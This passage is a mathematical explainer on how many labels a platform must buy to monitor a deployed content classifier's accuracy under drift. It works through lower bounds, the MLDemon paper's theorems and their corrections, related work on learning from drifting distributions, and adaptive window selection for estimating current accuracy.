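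Equal spacing also helps if neighbouring posts resemble one another. The analysis assumes that posts are drawn independently, but the 400-label schedule collects a whole batch in 24 minutes. If half of those posts come from one viral thread, the batch contains less information than 400 independent labels would.

### Why no monitor can buy many fewer labels

The paper's Lemma 4.2 combines the guarantee for periodic querying with a limit on all monitors. As printed, the limit is that no policy can achieve a query rate of ω(Δ/ε³) with monitoring risk O(ε). This is an error, because ω means "of a larger order than" and a monitor can always request more labels than it needs. The symbol should be o, "of a smaller order than", which means that any monitor with risk O(ε) must request labels at a rate of at least order Δ/ε³.

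The proof uses streams on which accuracy keeps moving between two values, one above the warning threshold ρ and one below it. It divides the deployment into windows of m = 6ε/Δ steps. At the end of each window, a fair coin toss sets the accuracy to ρ + 3ε or ρ − 3ε, and accuracy changes linearly in between. Accuracy therefore changes by at most 6ε per window, or Δ per step. The distribution of posts stays fixed while the classifier's chance of being right about them changes, so the unlabelled posts carry no information about the coin tosses. With ε = 0.05 and Δ = 10⁻⁷, a window lasts three million steps and accuracy moves between 15 percentage points above the threshold and 15 below it.

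To give the right verdict near a turning point, the monitor must determine how that coin landed. The chance of a correct prediction differs by at most 6ε between the coin's two outcomes. Since the average of n labels has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n), the monitor needs on the order of 1/ε² labels to tell the outcomes apart. Each coin affects accuracy for only two windows, or 12ε/Δ steps, and labels from other times carry no information about it. The monitor must therefore query about 1/ε² labels within about ε/Δ steps, a query rate of order Δ/ε³.

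The printed proof does not track which labels the monitor has queried. It gives the monitor every label in the surrounding windows and shows that even then the risk is at least of order √(Δ/ε). If the risk is at most ε, then ε is at least of order Δ^(1/3). This bound is true and useful, but it does not involve the query rate, so it can't establish that Q must be of order Δ/ε³.

We can fix the proof by counting only the labels that the monitor requests. Let ρ = 1/2 and ε ≤ 1/20, and suppose the monitor is even given the outcomes of all the other coins.

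1. The monitor buys labels at rate Q, so on average it has 12εQ/Δ labels from the steps that a given coin affects.
2. A standard measure of the evidence in one label, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its two possible distributions, is at most 75ε² here. The evidence from separate purchases adds up, even if the monitor decides on each one after seeing the last.
3. Suppose the average number of labels per coin is at most 1/(150ε²). The total evidence is then at most 1/2. By Pinsker's inequality, which turns this divergence into a limit on total variation distance, the monitor's records in the two cases are at a distance of at most 1/2. Its verdict near the turning point is then wrong with probability at least 1/4.
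4. For half of all steps, those within a quarter of a window of a turning point, accuracy is at least 1.5ε away from the threshold. The hinge risk is therefore at least 1/2 × 1.5ε × 1/4 = 3ε/16.

The assumption in the third item holds whenever Q ≤ Δ/(1800ε³), so any monitor with hinge risk below 3ε/16 must query at a rate above Δ/(1800ε³). Rescaling ε by a constant gives the lemma for any small tolerance. The same bound applies to the mean absolute error because it is never smaller than the hinge risk.

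This assumes that the monitor's estimate must be either above or below ρ. Under the paper's formula for the hinge risk, an estimate exactly equal to ρ never counts as wrong, so a monitor could report ρ forever and have zero risk, which can't be what the definition intended.

For the same risk, periodic querying needs a query rate about half a million times the rate that this proof shows to be necessary, because the constants in the two bounds are so different. A more careful proof would narrow the gap. The current lower bound shows how the number of labels has to grow as the drift gets faster or the tolerance gets smaller, but it is too loose to estimate how many moderators a platform should hire.

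### The combined loss

A platform that has put a price c on each label doesn't need to choose ε in advance, because the combined loss determines it. Ignoring constants, a risk of ε costs cΔ/ε³ in labels, so the platform wants to minimise

ε + cΔ/ε³.

The derivative is 1 − 3cΔ/ε⁴, which is zero at ε = (3cΔ)^(1/4). There the label cost is a third of the monitoring error, and the total is (4/3)(3cΔ)^(1/4). For a fixed price, the total grows as Δ^(1/4), so drift must be 16 times slower to halve the loss.

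No monitor can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. On the coin-toss streams with ε = (cΔ)^(1/4), a monitor that buys labels at a rate above Δ/(1800ε³) pays more than cΔ/(1800ε³) = (cΔ)^(1/4)/1800. A monitor that buys labels at a lower rate has a risk of at least 3(cΔ)^(1/4)/16. In both cases, the loss is at least a constant times (cΔ)^(1/4).

These are the main parts of Ginart and colleagues' Theorem 4.1. It concerns the worst expected loss over all streams that satisfy the drift bound, for long deployments and small Δ, and it holds for both the absolute and the hinge risk:

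- Part (i): periodic querying has a worst-case expected loss of Õ(Δ^(1/4)), where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are left out.
- Part (ii): so does MLDemon, the adaptive algorithm after which the paper is named, if its tolerance is of order Δ^(1/4) and its prior trust in the signal from unlabelled inputs is a constant below 1.
- Part (iv): no policy has a worst-case expected loss of a smaller order than Δ^(1/4).

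Part (iii) is a negative result about a policy that buys labels only when the inputs look unusual.

Part (ii) follows easily from part (i). MLDemon uses the same cycle as periodic querying but can extend the wait when the inputs suggest that accuracy is stable. In the estimation problem, the extension is at most ε/Δ steps, and accuracy can change by at most ε in that time. The risk therefore rises from ε to at most 2ε, and MLDemon never requests more labels than periodic querying. The theorem does not show either method to be better in the worst case.

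The table compares four ways of buying labels at Δ = 10⁻⁷ and c = 0.1. The error column shows the standard-deviation bound given above at the worst moment of the cycle, and the last column adds the label cost to that error.

| Schedule | Labels per batch | Wait (steps) | Query rate | Expected error at most | Combined loss at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper's formulas, ε = 0.05 | 6,640 | 150,000 | 4.2% | 0.021 | 0.026 |
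| n = 1/ε², ε = 0.05 | 400 | 249,800 | 0.16% | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| n = 1/ε², ε chosen for c = 0.1 | 4,080 | 76,200 | 5.1% | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| Every label, average of the last 29,240 | – | 0 | 100% | 0.004 | 0.104 |

The 400-label schedule is the cheapest one here that keeps the expected error below 0.05, but a tolerance of 0.05 is too loose at this label price, because a schedule that buys more labels cuts the combined loss by more than half. Buying every label gives by far the smallest error but also by far the largest combined loss.

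### If every label were free

If labels are free, the monitor can use all of them, and the only choice is how many recent labels to average. With the last r labels, the noise is at most 1/(2√r) and the staleness is at most about rΔ/2. Their sum is smallest at r = (2Δ)^(−2/3), where it equals (3/4)(2Δ)^(1/3). So a window of order Δ^(−2/3) steps gives an error of order Δ^(1/3). At Δ = 10⁻⁷, the best window is about 29,240 steps and the error is at most 0.0044.

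Even with unlimited labels, the error doesn't go to zero as the deployment gets longer, because using labels from before the window would increase the error. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) gives the general form of this result. A learner sees one draw per step from a drifting distribution over k outcomes and has to estimate the current distribution. If each step changes the distribution by at most Δ in total variation distance, the best achievable error in that distance is of order (kΔ)^(1/3), and the average of the latest (k/Δ²)^(1/3) draws achieves it up to a constant. Monitoring is the case k = 2, with the outcomes "right" and "wrong", for which total variation distance is |µ̂_t − µ_t|. Most of the paper is about how to choose the window when Δ is unknown.

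The Δ^(1/4) result stops applying once the error falls to the free-label rate. Keeping the error within ε requires a query rate of order Δ/ε³, which reaches 100% when ε is of order Δ^(1/3), so no budget can achieve an error of smaller order. A monitor that minimises the combined loss reaches this point when c falls to about Δ^(1/3), which is 0.005 in the running example. The platform should buy every label if labels are much cheaper than that, but if they are much more expensive, the best schedule leaves gaps between queries and has a loss of order (cΔ)^(1/4).

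### The history of the Δ^(1/3) rate

The Δ^(1/3) rate is much older than the monitoring problem. It comes from research on learning, where the task is to keep producing a good classifier as the data drift, and the learner usually receives the correct label after each prediction.

Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, study a model in which the inputs always come from the same distribution, but the correct rule for labelling them changes slowly, so that consecutive rules disagree on at most a fraction Δ of inputs. They justify this limit on drift with a coin-toss argument like the one against monitoring under arbitrary change.

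Their algorithm chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest recent examples. It keeps the probability of a mistake below ε as long as Δ is at most a constant times ε²/(d log(1/ε)), where d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how rich the set of possible rules is. Solving for ε gives an error of about (dΔ)^(1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is smaller than Δ^(1/3) when Δ is small and d is fixed.

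The exponent is better because these labels contain no noise. If the correct rule is in the learner's set and doesn't change, one mistake is enough to eliminate a candidate, so about 1/ε labels are enough to detect a rule with an error rate of ε. Under drift, even the current rule may disagree with some older examples, but slow drift keeps such disagreements few. A monitor needs more labels, about 1/ε² to measure accuracy to within ε, because a classifier with 90% accuracy is right on some examples and wrong on others even without drift.

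Bartlett introduced the present form of the drift bound in 1992. It allows both inputs and answers to drift as long as their joint distribution moves by at most Δ per step. The learner no longer has a perfect rule to find, so it tries to do almost as well as the best one available. *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996) shows that a learner can stay within ε of the best rule if the drift per step is at most of order ε³/(d log(1/ε)), and cannot if it is of larger order than ε³/d. Apart from the factor d, the first expression has the same form as the condition on Δ for periodic querying. Solving for ε now gives (dΔ)^(1/3).

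*The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment* (Long, 1999) removed the remaining logarithm. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) credits Long with the upper bound of order (dΔ)^(1/3) and Barve and Long with the proof that it is tight. The 2012 paper also rederives the rate in a few lines. A learner that uses only the last m examples has a statistical error of order √(d/m) and a drift error of about mΔ. The best m is of order (d/Δ²)^(1/3), which makes the total error of order (dΔ)^(1/3).

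Mohri and Muñoz Medina also replace the distance between distributions with a smaller quantity, the largest change in expected loss for any rule in the learner's set. A monitor tracks only one rule, the deployed classifier, so this quantity is just the change in that classifier's accuracy. The same replacement works in the analysis of periodic querying, which uses total variation distance only to bound how much accuracy can change.

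The same balance appears in online learning. In *Regret Minimization With Concept Drift*, Crammer, Even-Dar and colleagues let an adversary choose a completely different input distribution at each step, provided that consecutive target rules disagree on inputs drawn from that distribution with probability at most λ, which plays the role of Δ. Their method runs an ordinary online-learning algorithm and restarts it after on the order of λ^(−2/3) steps. Its average regret against the best slowly changing sequence of rules is of order λ^(1/3). Crammer and colleagues point out that this average, like monitoring regret, need not vanish in the long run.

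In most of this work, the learner receives every label. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) comes closer to monitoring in one variant, where the learner decides after each prediction whether to request the correct answer. The paper bounds both the error rate and the expected number of requests. But the labels are noise-free, as in Helmbold and Long's model, and the learner requests them to improve the classifier rather than to measure its accuracy.

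*Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives recent results on the distinction between the two exponents. It studies classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary, when each label may be flipped with a probability that depends on the input but stays below a fixed noise limit under 1/2. With unlimited computing time, a learner can reach an excess error of order Δ^(1/2), apart from logarithms, which is the same order as without noise. The paper's fast algorithm guarantees only an error of order Δ^(1/3) above the noise limit, using batches of about Δ^(−2/3) examples. The paper also gives evidence that no fast algorithm can do better, though this depends on an unproven conjecture about a broad class of algorithms. A monitor can reach its best achievable rate with a fast algorithm, because it only has to compute an average.

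A monitor can come close to the better exponent if the deployed model is very accurate. The standard deviation of a batch average is √(µ(1 − µ)/n), which reaches its maximum of 1/(2√n) only at 50% accuracy. At 99% accuracy, the monitor needs about 25 times fewer labels for the same precision. When errors are this rare, about 1/ε labels are enough to confirm that the error rate is still of order ε, and the required query rate falls from order Δ/ε³ to order Δ/ε². Because the drift bound prevents accuracy from collapsing between two batches, the monitor can use small batches while its estimate stays close to 100% and larger ones if the estimate starts to fall.

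## What the drift bound says about difficulty, and how regret is averaged over a deployment

A monitor needs labels at a rate of order Δ/ε³, so halving the tolerance ε requires eight times as many labels. At a fixed tolerance, the number of labels is proportional to the drift Δ, so a platform whose data drift a tenth as fast needs a tenth as many.

The combined loss falls much less. It is of order (cΔ)^(1/4), so drift that is ten times slower lowers it only by a factor of 10^(1/4), or about 1.8. This is because a platform minimising the combined loss would respond to the slower drift by tightening its tolerance by a factor of 1.8. The tighter tolerance requires more labels, which uses up most of the saving, so spending on labels also falls by a factor of only 1.8. Labels that are ten times cheaper also reduce the loss by a factor of 1.8, but the platform then buys 5.6 times as many.

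### From drift per post to drift per day

Few people have any intuition for a change of 10⁻⁷ per post, so it helps to convert Δ into drift per day. If N posts arrive each day, accuracy can change by at most D = NΔ per day. The number of labels per day is then of order

N × Δ/ε³ = D/ε³.

The traffic N cancels out. If accuracy can change by one percentage point a day and the tolerance is 0.05, the formula gives 0.01/0.05³ = 80 labels a day, whether the platform handles 24,000 posts a day or 24 million.

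The number of labels actually needed depends on the schedule. Collecting 400 labels every two and a half days, or 160 a day, keeps the expected error below 0.05. With equally spaced labels, about 68 a day are enough if the monitor averages the latest 225. Ginart and colleagues' formulas require up to 4,400 a day, partly because they also make large errors rare at every step. So 80 a day is about right for a platform that only needs to limit expected error.

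Traffic still matters in three situations, the most obvious being a system with too few inputs. Suppose a hospital model reads 20 scans a day and its accuracy can change by one point a day. Even if experts check every scan, the lowest error bound is 7.5 points (5 from noise and 2.5 from staleness), using a window of the last 100 scans, or five days.

Traffic also matters to a platform that minimises the combined loss, because that loss counts the monitoring error once per post. With ten times the traffic and the same drift per day, the platform minimises its loss by buying 5.6 times as many labels a day. Some drift depends on use rather than on time. If spammers change their wording after every thousand bans, the data on a busier platform drifts faster per day, and the platform needs more labels.

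### Which limit comes first

Ginart and colleagues state their rates for long deployments and small drift, in that order. They define L = O(Δ^k) as

lim_(Δ→0) lim_(T→∞) L ≤ c₀Δ^k

for some constant c₀. Read literally, this leaves Δ on the right after the limit has removed it from the left. The sensible reading is that T goes to infinity first, with Δ fixed, and that the resulting loss divided by Δ^k stays bounded as Δ shrinks.

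Letting T grow first removes start-up costs, including any large errors that the monitor makes before its first batch is complete.

Taking the limits in the opposite order would make the problem trivial. With T fixed and Δ shrinking, the monitor can buy no labels and report the launch accuracy µ_0 at every step. If µ_0 is exact, the error at step t is at most tΔ, so the average error is at most about TΔ/2, which is far smaller than Δ^(1/4) when Δ is tiny.

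In the running example, with Δ = 10⁻⁷ and c = 0.1, the best schedule in the previous section had a combined loss of at most 0.021. Reporting µ_0 and buying nothing has a lower guaranteed loss for any deployment shorter than about 420,000 posts, or 17 days at 1,000 posts an hour. The Δ^(1/4) rate describes deployments much longer than that.

In such a deployment, regret per step settles at a positive level, so even for the best monitor total regret grows in proportion to T, and the second year of monitoring adds as much regret as the first.

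### Limiting the total drift instead

The drift bound limits the change at each step to at most Δ. A weaker assumption limits only the total drift V_T, the sum of these changes over the whole deployment. Any stream that satisfies the drift bound has a total drift of at most TΔ, and so an average drift V_T/T of at most Δ, but a stream with a small average drift can still contain large jumps.

Periodic querying needs only the weaker assumption to keep its average error small. Suppose the schedule repeats every P steps. At any moment, the n latest labels all come from the last P steps, so their staleness is at most the sum of the accuracy changes over those steps. Now add up the staleness over the whole deployment. Each individual change appears in the sums for at most P different steps, so the total is at most P × V_T. Dividing by T gives

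average staleness ≤ P × V_T/T.

With the noise of a batch average added, the mean absolute error is at most 1/(2√n) + P × V_T/T. This has the same form as the earlier bound, with the average drift in place of Δ, and the rest of the calculation carries over. The monitor needs labels at a rate of about 2V_T/(Tε³), and its best combined loss is of order (cV_T/T)^(1/4). No monitor can improve on that order, because the coin-toss streams from the previous section, built with Δ = V_T/T, stay within the budget. (If V_T is below ε, the monitor needs no labels, since accuracy never moves far enough from µ_0 to matter.)

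### One large jump

The per-step bound also gives a guarantee at each moment, which the average does not. Suppose a deployment lasts ten million posts, about fourteen months. Accuracy is 0.90 until a policy change at noon one day permanently cuts it to 0.60. The platform uses the schedule that buys 400 labels and then waits 249,800 steps, designed for Δ = 10⁻⁷ and ε = 0.05. The drop of 0.30 is three million times that Δ.

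At worst, the jump comes just after a batch. The monitor then reports about 0.90 for the next 250,000 posts, which adds 0.3 × 250,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0075 to the average error. Noise adds at most 0.025, so the mean absolute error over the deployment stays below 0.033, which is within the tolerance. The schedule would still meet the tolerance with three such jumps.

But for more than ten days the platform believes its classifier is right 90% of the time when it is right only 60% of the time, and the classifier makes about 75,000 more wrong decisions than the platform expects. A guarantee on the average permits this, so it is not enough for a platform that wants to catch sudden failures.

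Spacing the labels evenly gives a much earlier warning. Labeling one post in every 625 uses as many labels as the batch schedule, but the average of the last 400 labels starts to fall right after the jump. If the warning threshold is 0.85, the expected estimate crosses it when a sixth of those labels come from after the jump. That takes about 42,000 posts, or less than two days, whereas the batch schedule takes five days on average and ten at worst.

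### Counting the changes

A different kind of budget limits how many times the distribution changes but lets each change be any size. The table gives the three measures for three invented streams of ten million posts. All figures are for accuracy, so those for the full distributions could be larger.

| Accuracy over the deployment | Largest step | Total change | Number of changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
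| Slides steadily from 0.90 to 0.80 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 10 million |
| Falls once from 0.90 to 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Switches between 0.90 and 0.89 every 10,000 posts | 0.01 | 10 | 999 |

Each measure ranks a different stream as hardest: the single fall by largest step, the steady slide by number of changes, and the switching stream by total change. Yet for a platform with a tolerance of 0.05, the switching stream is the easiest, because a constant estimate of 0.895 is never off by more than 0.005.

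A limit on the number of changes is useful when changes are rare and large, such as policy revisions or software updates. If every label is free and the change times are known, the monitor can average all the labels since the latest change. With S changes, its average error is then of order √(S/T). Under a total-drift budget, the corresponding order is (V_T/T)^(1/3), which is worse when S and V_T stay fixed as T grows. This is because a fixed total drift can be spread over more and more changes, each too small to detect.

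### When average regret vanishes

The total-drift budget comes from operations research. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013) introduced it as the "variation budget" in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*. In their problem, a decision-maker picks a point at each step, incurs a loss given by an unknown convex function, and sees a noisy measurement of the loss or its slope. The function may change between steps, and V_T is the sum over all steps of the largest change in its value at any point. As in monitoring, they measure regret against an oracle that makes the best choice at every step.

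If V_T grows more slowly than T, some policy has an average regret that tends to zero, but if V_T grows in proportion to T, every policy's worst-case average regret stays above some positive constant.

To prove the positive half, they take an algorithm that competes well with the best fixed choice and restart it every B steps. If its regret against the best fixed choice over B steps is G(B), the total regret is at most

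⌈T/B⌉ × G(B) + 2B × V_T,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The second term is the cost of treating the function as fixed within a block, and it has the same form as the staleness of periodic querying. For convex costs with noisy slopes, G(B) is of order √B. The best block length is then of order (T/V_T)^(2/3), and total regret is of order V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3). Besbes and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. If the costs are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, the order falls to √(V_T T). These rates assume a V_T of at least 1. Smaller budgets follow the same formulas until drift is too slight to matter, which for convex costs with noisy slopes happens when V_T is of order T^(−1/2).

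*Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) applies the budget V_T to a gambler who chooses one of K slot machines at each step and sees only that machine's payout. For V_T between 1/K and T/K, the smallest possible total regret is of order (KV_T)^(1/3) T^(2/3), apart from a factor logarithmic in K. The paper contrasts this with earlier results of order √T for a finite number of changes.

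The gambler's regret divided by T is of order (V_T/T)^(1/3) for fixed K, whereas a monitor's is of order (V_T/T)^(1/4). The exponents differ because the gambler loses only ε by trying the worse of two machines that differ by ε, so each trial loses less as the difference shrinks. A label costs c however small the change that the monitor is looking for. If a label cost cε instead, the monitor would minimise ε + cV_T/(Tε²), and its exponent would also be 1/3.

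In monitoring too, average regret vanishes if V_T/T tends to zero, and otherwise it need not. Besbes and colleagues give an example of a sequence that never converges even though its step at time t has size t^(−1/2), so V_T is of order √T. If accuracy changed this way, a monitor's average regret would be of order T^(−1/8). This tends to zero, but a deployment would have to last 10,000 times longer to reduce it by a factor of about three.

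Real drift also probably doesn't slow down in this way. Slang, news and spam tactics don't seem to change less each year that a model is in service. If they keep changing at a steady rate, V_T is proportional to T, and a longer deployment doesn't lower the average regret.

Setting up these policies requires knowing V_T in advance. In one of the 2013 paper's examples, a policy is set up for a constant budget but the actual budget grows as T^(1/4), which weakens the guarantee on total regret from order T^(3/4) to order T^(11/12). *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) compared bandit algorithms that are not given the budget.

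Regret also depends on the choice of oracle. *Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit* (2022) limits how often the oracle may switch machines. With no switches allowed, the oracle is the best fixed choice in hindsight, and with no limit, it is the oracle that Besbes and colleagues use. This limit applies to the benchmark, so it differs from a budget on the number of changes, which applies to the data.

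### Averaging over time when every label is free

Most lower bounds for drifting data concern the error at one moment, so the average error over a deployment could still be of a smaller order if hard moments are rare. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift*, rule this out for estimating a drifting distribution over k outcomes from one draw per step. When Δ is below 1/k, the best achievable average error over an arbitrarily long run is of order (kΔ)^(1/3), the same order as the error at a single moment.

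The older constructions keep the distribution constant until shortly before the moment of interest, which makes earlier estimates easy. Mazzetto and Upfal instead divide time into blocks. Each block starts and ends with all outcomes equally likely, and in between the distribution drifts in a direction that the learner doesn't know. Draws from other blocks carry no information about that direction, so the learner has to estimate it from scratch in each block, and there is no long period of easy estimates to lower the average regret.

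On the worst streams, a monitor that receives every label therefore has an error of order Δ^(1/3) when averaged over the deployment, not only at the worst moments.

### Why Δ can overstate the difficulty

Total variation distance also counts changes that hardly affect accuracy. Suppose a tournament raises the share of posts about football from 10% to 40% in a day, and posts on each subject otherwise stay the same. The total variation distance between the two days is 0.30. If the classifier is right on 92% of football posts and 90% of others, its accuracy rises by only 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006. At a tolerance of 0.05, the rule D/ε³ gives 2,400 labels a day if D is 0.30 and 48 if D is 0.006. Periodic querying needs only the 48. A platform that sets Δ by measuring how fast its inputs move may therefore buy far too many labels.

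Changes can also cancel out. Mazzetto and Upfal describe a sequence of distributions in which a share 1 − Δ of the probability never moves, while the remaining Δ goes to a new outcome at every step. On a social network, Δ could be the share of posts about the joke of the day. Consecutive distributions are Δ apart, so the drift bound allows for a distance of 100Δ after a hundred steps, but any two distributions in the sequence are only Δ apart.

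This gap can be large. If accuracy fluctuates within a band of width 0.001, the drift bound with Δ = 0.001 guarantees only an error within about 9 points, even with every label, because it must also cover a steady decline. If the band were known, a monitor could average all its labels and get within about 0.1 points. Total drift, V_T, is no better here, since it adds up all the fluctuations.

Mazzetto and Upfal therefore limit the distance between the current distribution and each earlier one, instead of the distance per step. In one case, they let distributions k steps apart differ by at most Δk^p, for some power p up to 1. For a fixed number of outcomes, the best error is then of order Δ^(1/(2p+1)). This is the familiar Δ^(1/3) when p = 1. It is Δ^(1/2) when p = 1/2, which matches a random walk, whose typical distance from its start grows as the square root of the number of steps.

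### Thresholds and random walks

The worst case is also pessimistic about the decision problem, where the platform only wants to know whether accuracy is above a threshold ρ. If the latest estimate is far above ρ, the monitor can safely wait longer. MLDemon defines the margin as

ℓ_t = max(|µ̂_t − ρ| − ε, 0)

and can extend its wait by up to about ℓ_t/Δ steps, the time that accuracy would need to cross the margin at full speed. With ρ = 0.85, ε = 0.05 and Δ = 10⁻⁷, an estimate of 0.95 gives a margin of 0.05 and about three more weeks without labels. On the worst streams accuracy stays close to the threshold, so the margin saves nothing.

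To study more typical streams, Ginart and colleagues let accuracy follow a random walk that moves by a random amount between −Δ and Δ at each step and stays between 0 and 1. (The printed formula swaps "min" and "max", which would make accuracy 0 at every step.) In the long run, the walk spends about equal time at every level of accuracy, so it is usually far from the threshold. The typical wait between batches of labels is then of order 1/Δ instead of ε/Δ. With about 1/ε² labels per batch, Lemma 4.5 gives a query rate of order Δ/ε², up to logarithmic factors, and a hinge risk of order ε at most. The proof uses the average margin, although short waits near the threshold account for a disproportionate share of the labels. Counting them properly adds only another logarithmic factor.

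Theorem 4.4 applies this to the combined loss. On the random walk, MLDemon's expected loss is at most of order Δ^(1/12) times that of periodic querying, again ignoring logarithms. At Δ = 10⁻⁷, this bound is about a quarter of periodic querying's loss, before constants. The gain grows very slowly as Δ shrinks, since Δ has to fall by a factor of 4,096 to halve the bound on the ratio.

The printed proof doesn't match the theorem. The theorem sets MLDemon's tolerance ε at order Δ^(1/4). Lemma 4.5 then gives a query rate of order Δ^(1/2) but bounds the risk only at order Δ^(1/4), so the bound on the combined loss is no better than for periodic querying. The exponent 1/12 comes from a different tolerance. Minimising ε + cΔ/ε² gives an ε and a loss of order Δ^(1/3), and dividing that loss by the Δ^(1/4) for periodic querying leaves Δ^(1/12). The appendix states the Δ^(1/3) loss without setting ε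 to that order. The tolerance must also exceed Δ^(1/3) by a logarithmic factor to meet the condition for the guarantee on each batch.

The theorem still holds at its stated tolerance, because the lemma overstates the risk. On the random walk, accuracy is within ε of the threshold for a fraction of the time of order ε, and a wrong verdict there incurs a loss of at most ε. Further from the threshold, wrong verdicts are very rare. The hinge risk is therefore of order ε², not ε. With ε of order Δ^(1/4), MLDemon's risk and query rate are both of order Δ^(1/2), up to logarithmic factors. Periodic querying with the same tolerance still requests labels at a rate of order Δ^(1/4), so the ratio is of order Δ^(1/4), which is a bigger gain than the one stated in the theorem.

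However, this compares MLDemon with a schedule designed for steady drift in one direction. In k steps, a random walk typically moves a distance of order Δ√k, not kΔ. A periodic schedule based on this could wait (ε/Δ)² steps between batches, so it would need labels at a rate of only Δ²/ε⁴. Minimising ε² + cΔ²/ε⁴ gives a loss of order Δ^(2/3), which is smaller than MLDemon's Δ^(1/2). So knowing that drift is random reduces the loss more than using the margin does. But that schedule could fail badly if the drift had a consistent direction, whereas MLDemon would keep its worst-case guarantee.

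The random walk is also a poor model of a deployed classifier. At Δ = 10⁻⁷, accuracy typically moves by only about 0.02 percentage points in ten million posts, and at 1,000 posts an hour it would take millions of years to spread evenly between 0 and 1. Spreading evenly would still take years if the steps were large enough to move accuracy by a percentage point on a typical day. The classifier would by then have spent as much time below 10% accuracy as above 90%, and its owners would have withdrawn it long before that.

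A monitor can use the margin even if drift isn't a random walk, though. If accuracy stays a distance m above the threshold, with m larger than ε, the same reasoning gives a query rate of order Δ/(ε²m) instead of Δ/ε³. With drift of one point a day, a tolerance of 0.02 and a margin of 0.10, that is about 250 labels a day instead of 1,250, ignoring constants. If the monitor also used smaller batches while the margin was wide, it would need only about Δ/m³, or 10 labels a day, because the margin would replace the tolerance in the formula.

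## When the size of the drift is unknown

A platform that sets up periodic querying has to enter a value for Δ, which nobody knows. The value can't be worked out from the labels, since a steady stream and one that changes by the maximum amount at every step can produce the same record. Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data*, describe the effects of a wrong guess. If the guess is too high, the method discards old data it could have used, and its estimate is noisier than necessary. If the guess is too low, the method relies on outdated data.

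In the running example, with Δ = 10⁻⁷ and every label free, the best window limits the error to about 0.4 percentage points. Guessing Δ a hundred times too high raises this limit to 1.4 points, and guessing it a hundred times too low raises it to 3.2. The consequences are worse when labels must be bought. With the high guess, the monitor buys a hundred times as many labels as it needs. With the low guess, accuracy can move a hundred times further than planned before the next batch.

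### Letting the labels choose the window

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, avoid the guess by comparing averages over windows of different lengths. (This is not the Han of the prediction-set experiments described earlier.) They divide time into periods, such as days, and assume that the monitor receives at least one label in each. The method estimates accuracy in period t in four steps.

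1. For every k from 1 to t, it averages the labels from the last k periods. Call this average µ̂_k.
2. It calculates a noise allowance for each average:

   ψ̂_k = v̂_k √(2 log(2/δ′)/B_k) + 8M log(2/δ′)/(3(B_k − 1)).

Here B_k is the number of labels in the window, v̂_k is their standard deviation, δ′ is a small probability of failure, and M is the range of a single outcome, which is 1 for right-or-wrong labels. For a window with only one label, the allowance is M.
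3. It compares each window with every shorter window i. If the two averages differ by more than the sum of their noise allowances, the excess is a sign of drift. The detected bias φ̂_k is the largest such excess, or zero if there is none.
4. It chooses the k with the smallest φ̂_k + ψ̂_k and reports µ̂_k.

In the third step, which matters most, the monitor compares an average with averages that contain fewer old labels, because it doesn't know the true current accuracy. The noise allowance comes from Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the variance of the labels, so a very accurate model needs fewer labels than it would with Hoeffding's inequality.

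Suppose a policy change has cut a classifier's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.60, and the monitor has 400 labels from each of the last six periods. From the latest period to the earliest, the classifier was correct on 244, 236, 358, 362, 360 and 360 of the 400. The table uses the settings from the paper's experiments, δ′ = 0.1 and M = 0. These settings remove the second term of the noise allowance.

| Periods in window | Average | Noise allowance | Detected bias | Sum |
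| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.060 | 0 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.698 | 0.032 | 0.023 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.108 |
| 5 | 0.780 | 0.023 | 0.115 | 0.138 |
| 6 | 0.800 | 0.020 | 0.138 | 0.158 |

The sum is smallest for two periods, so the monitor reports 0.60, which is correct. It detected the change without being given its time or size.

The method is less sensitive to smaller changes. It is certain to prefer a shorter window with no detected bias to a longer one only if their averages differ by more than twice the shorter window's noise allowance. If accuracy had fallen to 0.80 instead, and every average had matched its expected value, the monitor would have used four periods and reported 0.85. The sum for that window would have been only 0.022, while the error would have been 0.05, so the sum is useful for choosing a window but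 isn't a margin of error.

### The oracle inequality and its two examples

Theorem 3.1 compares the method with someone who knows how accuracy has changed. Let φ_k be the largest difference between the current accuracy and the accuracy in any of the last k periods, and let ψ_k be the noise bound calculated from the true variance. With δ′ = δ/(3t), the reported estimate satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

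|µ̂ − µ_t| ≲ min over k of (φ_k + ψ_k),

where ≲ leaves out constants and a factor logarithmic in t and 1/δ. Statisticians call this an oracle inequality: the method does almost as well as if an oracle had chosen the window with the best bound.

The proof assumes that every average is within φ_k + ψ̂_k of the truth and considers two cases. If the chosen window is longer than the best one, the third step compared the two, and a large difference would have increased the chosen window's sum. If the chosen window is shorter, it has no more bias than the best window, and its noise allowance can't be much larger, or it would not have had the smallest sum. In both cases, the error is at most 3(φ_k + ψ̂_k) for the best k.

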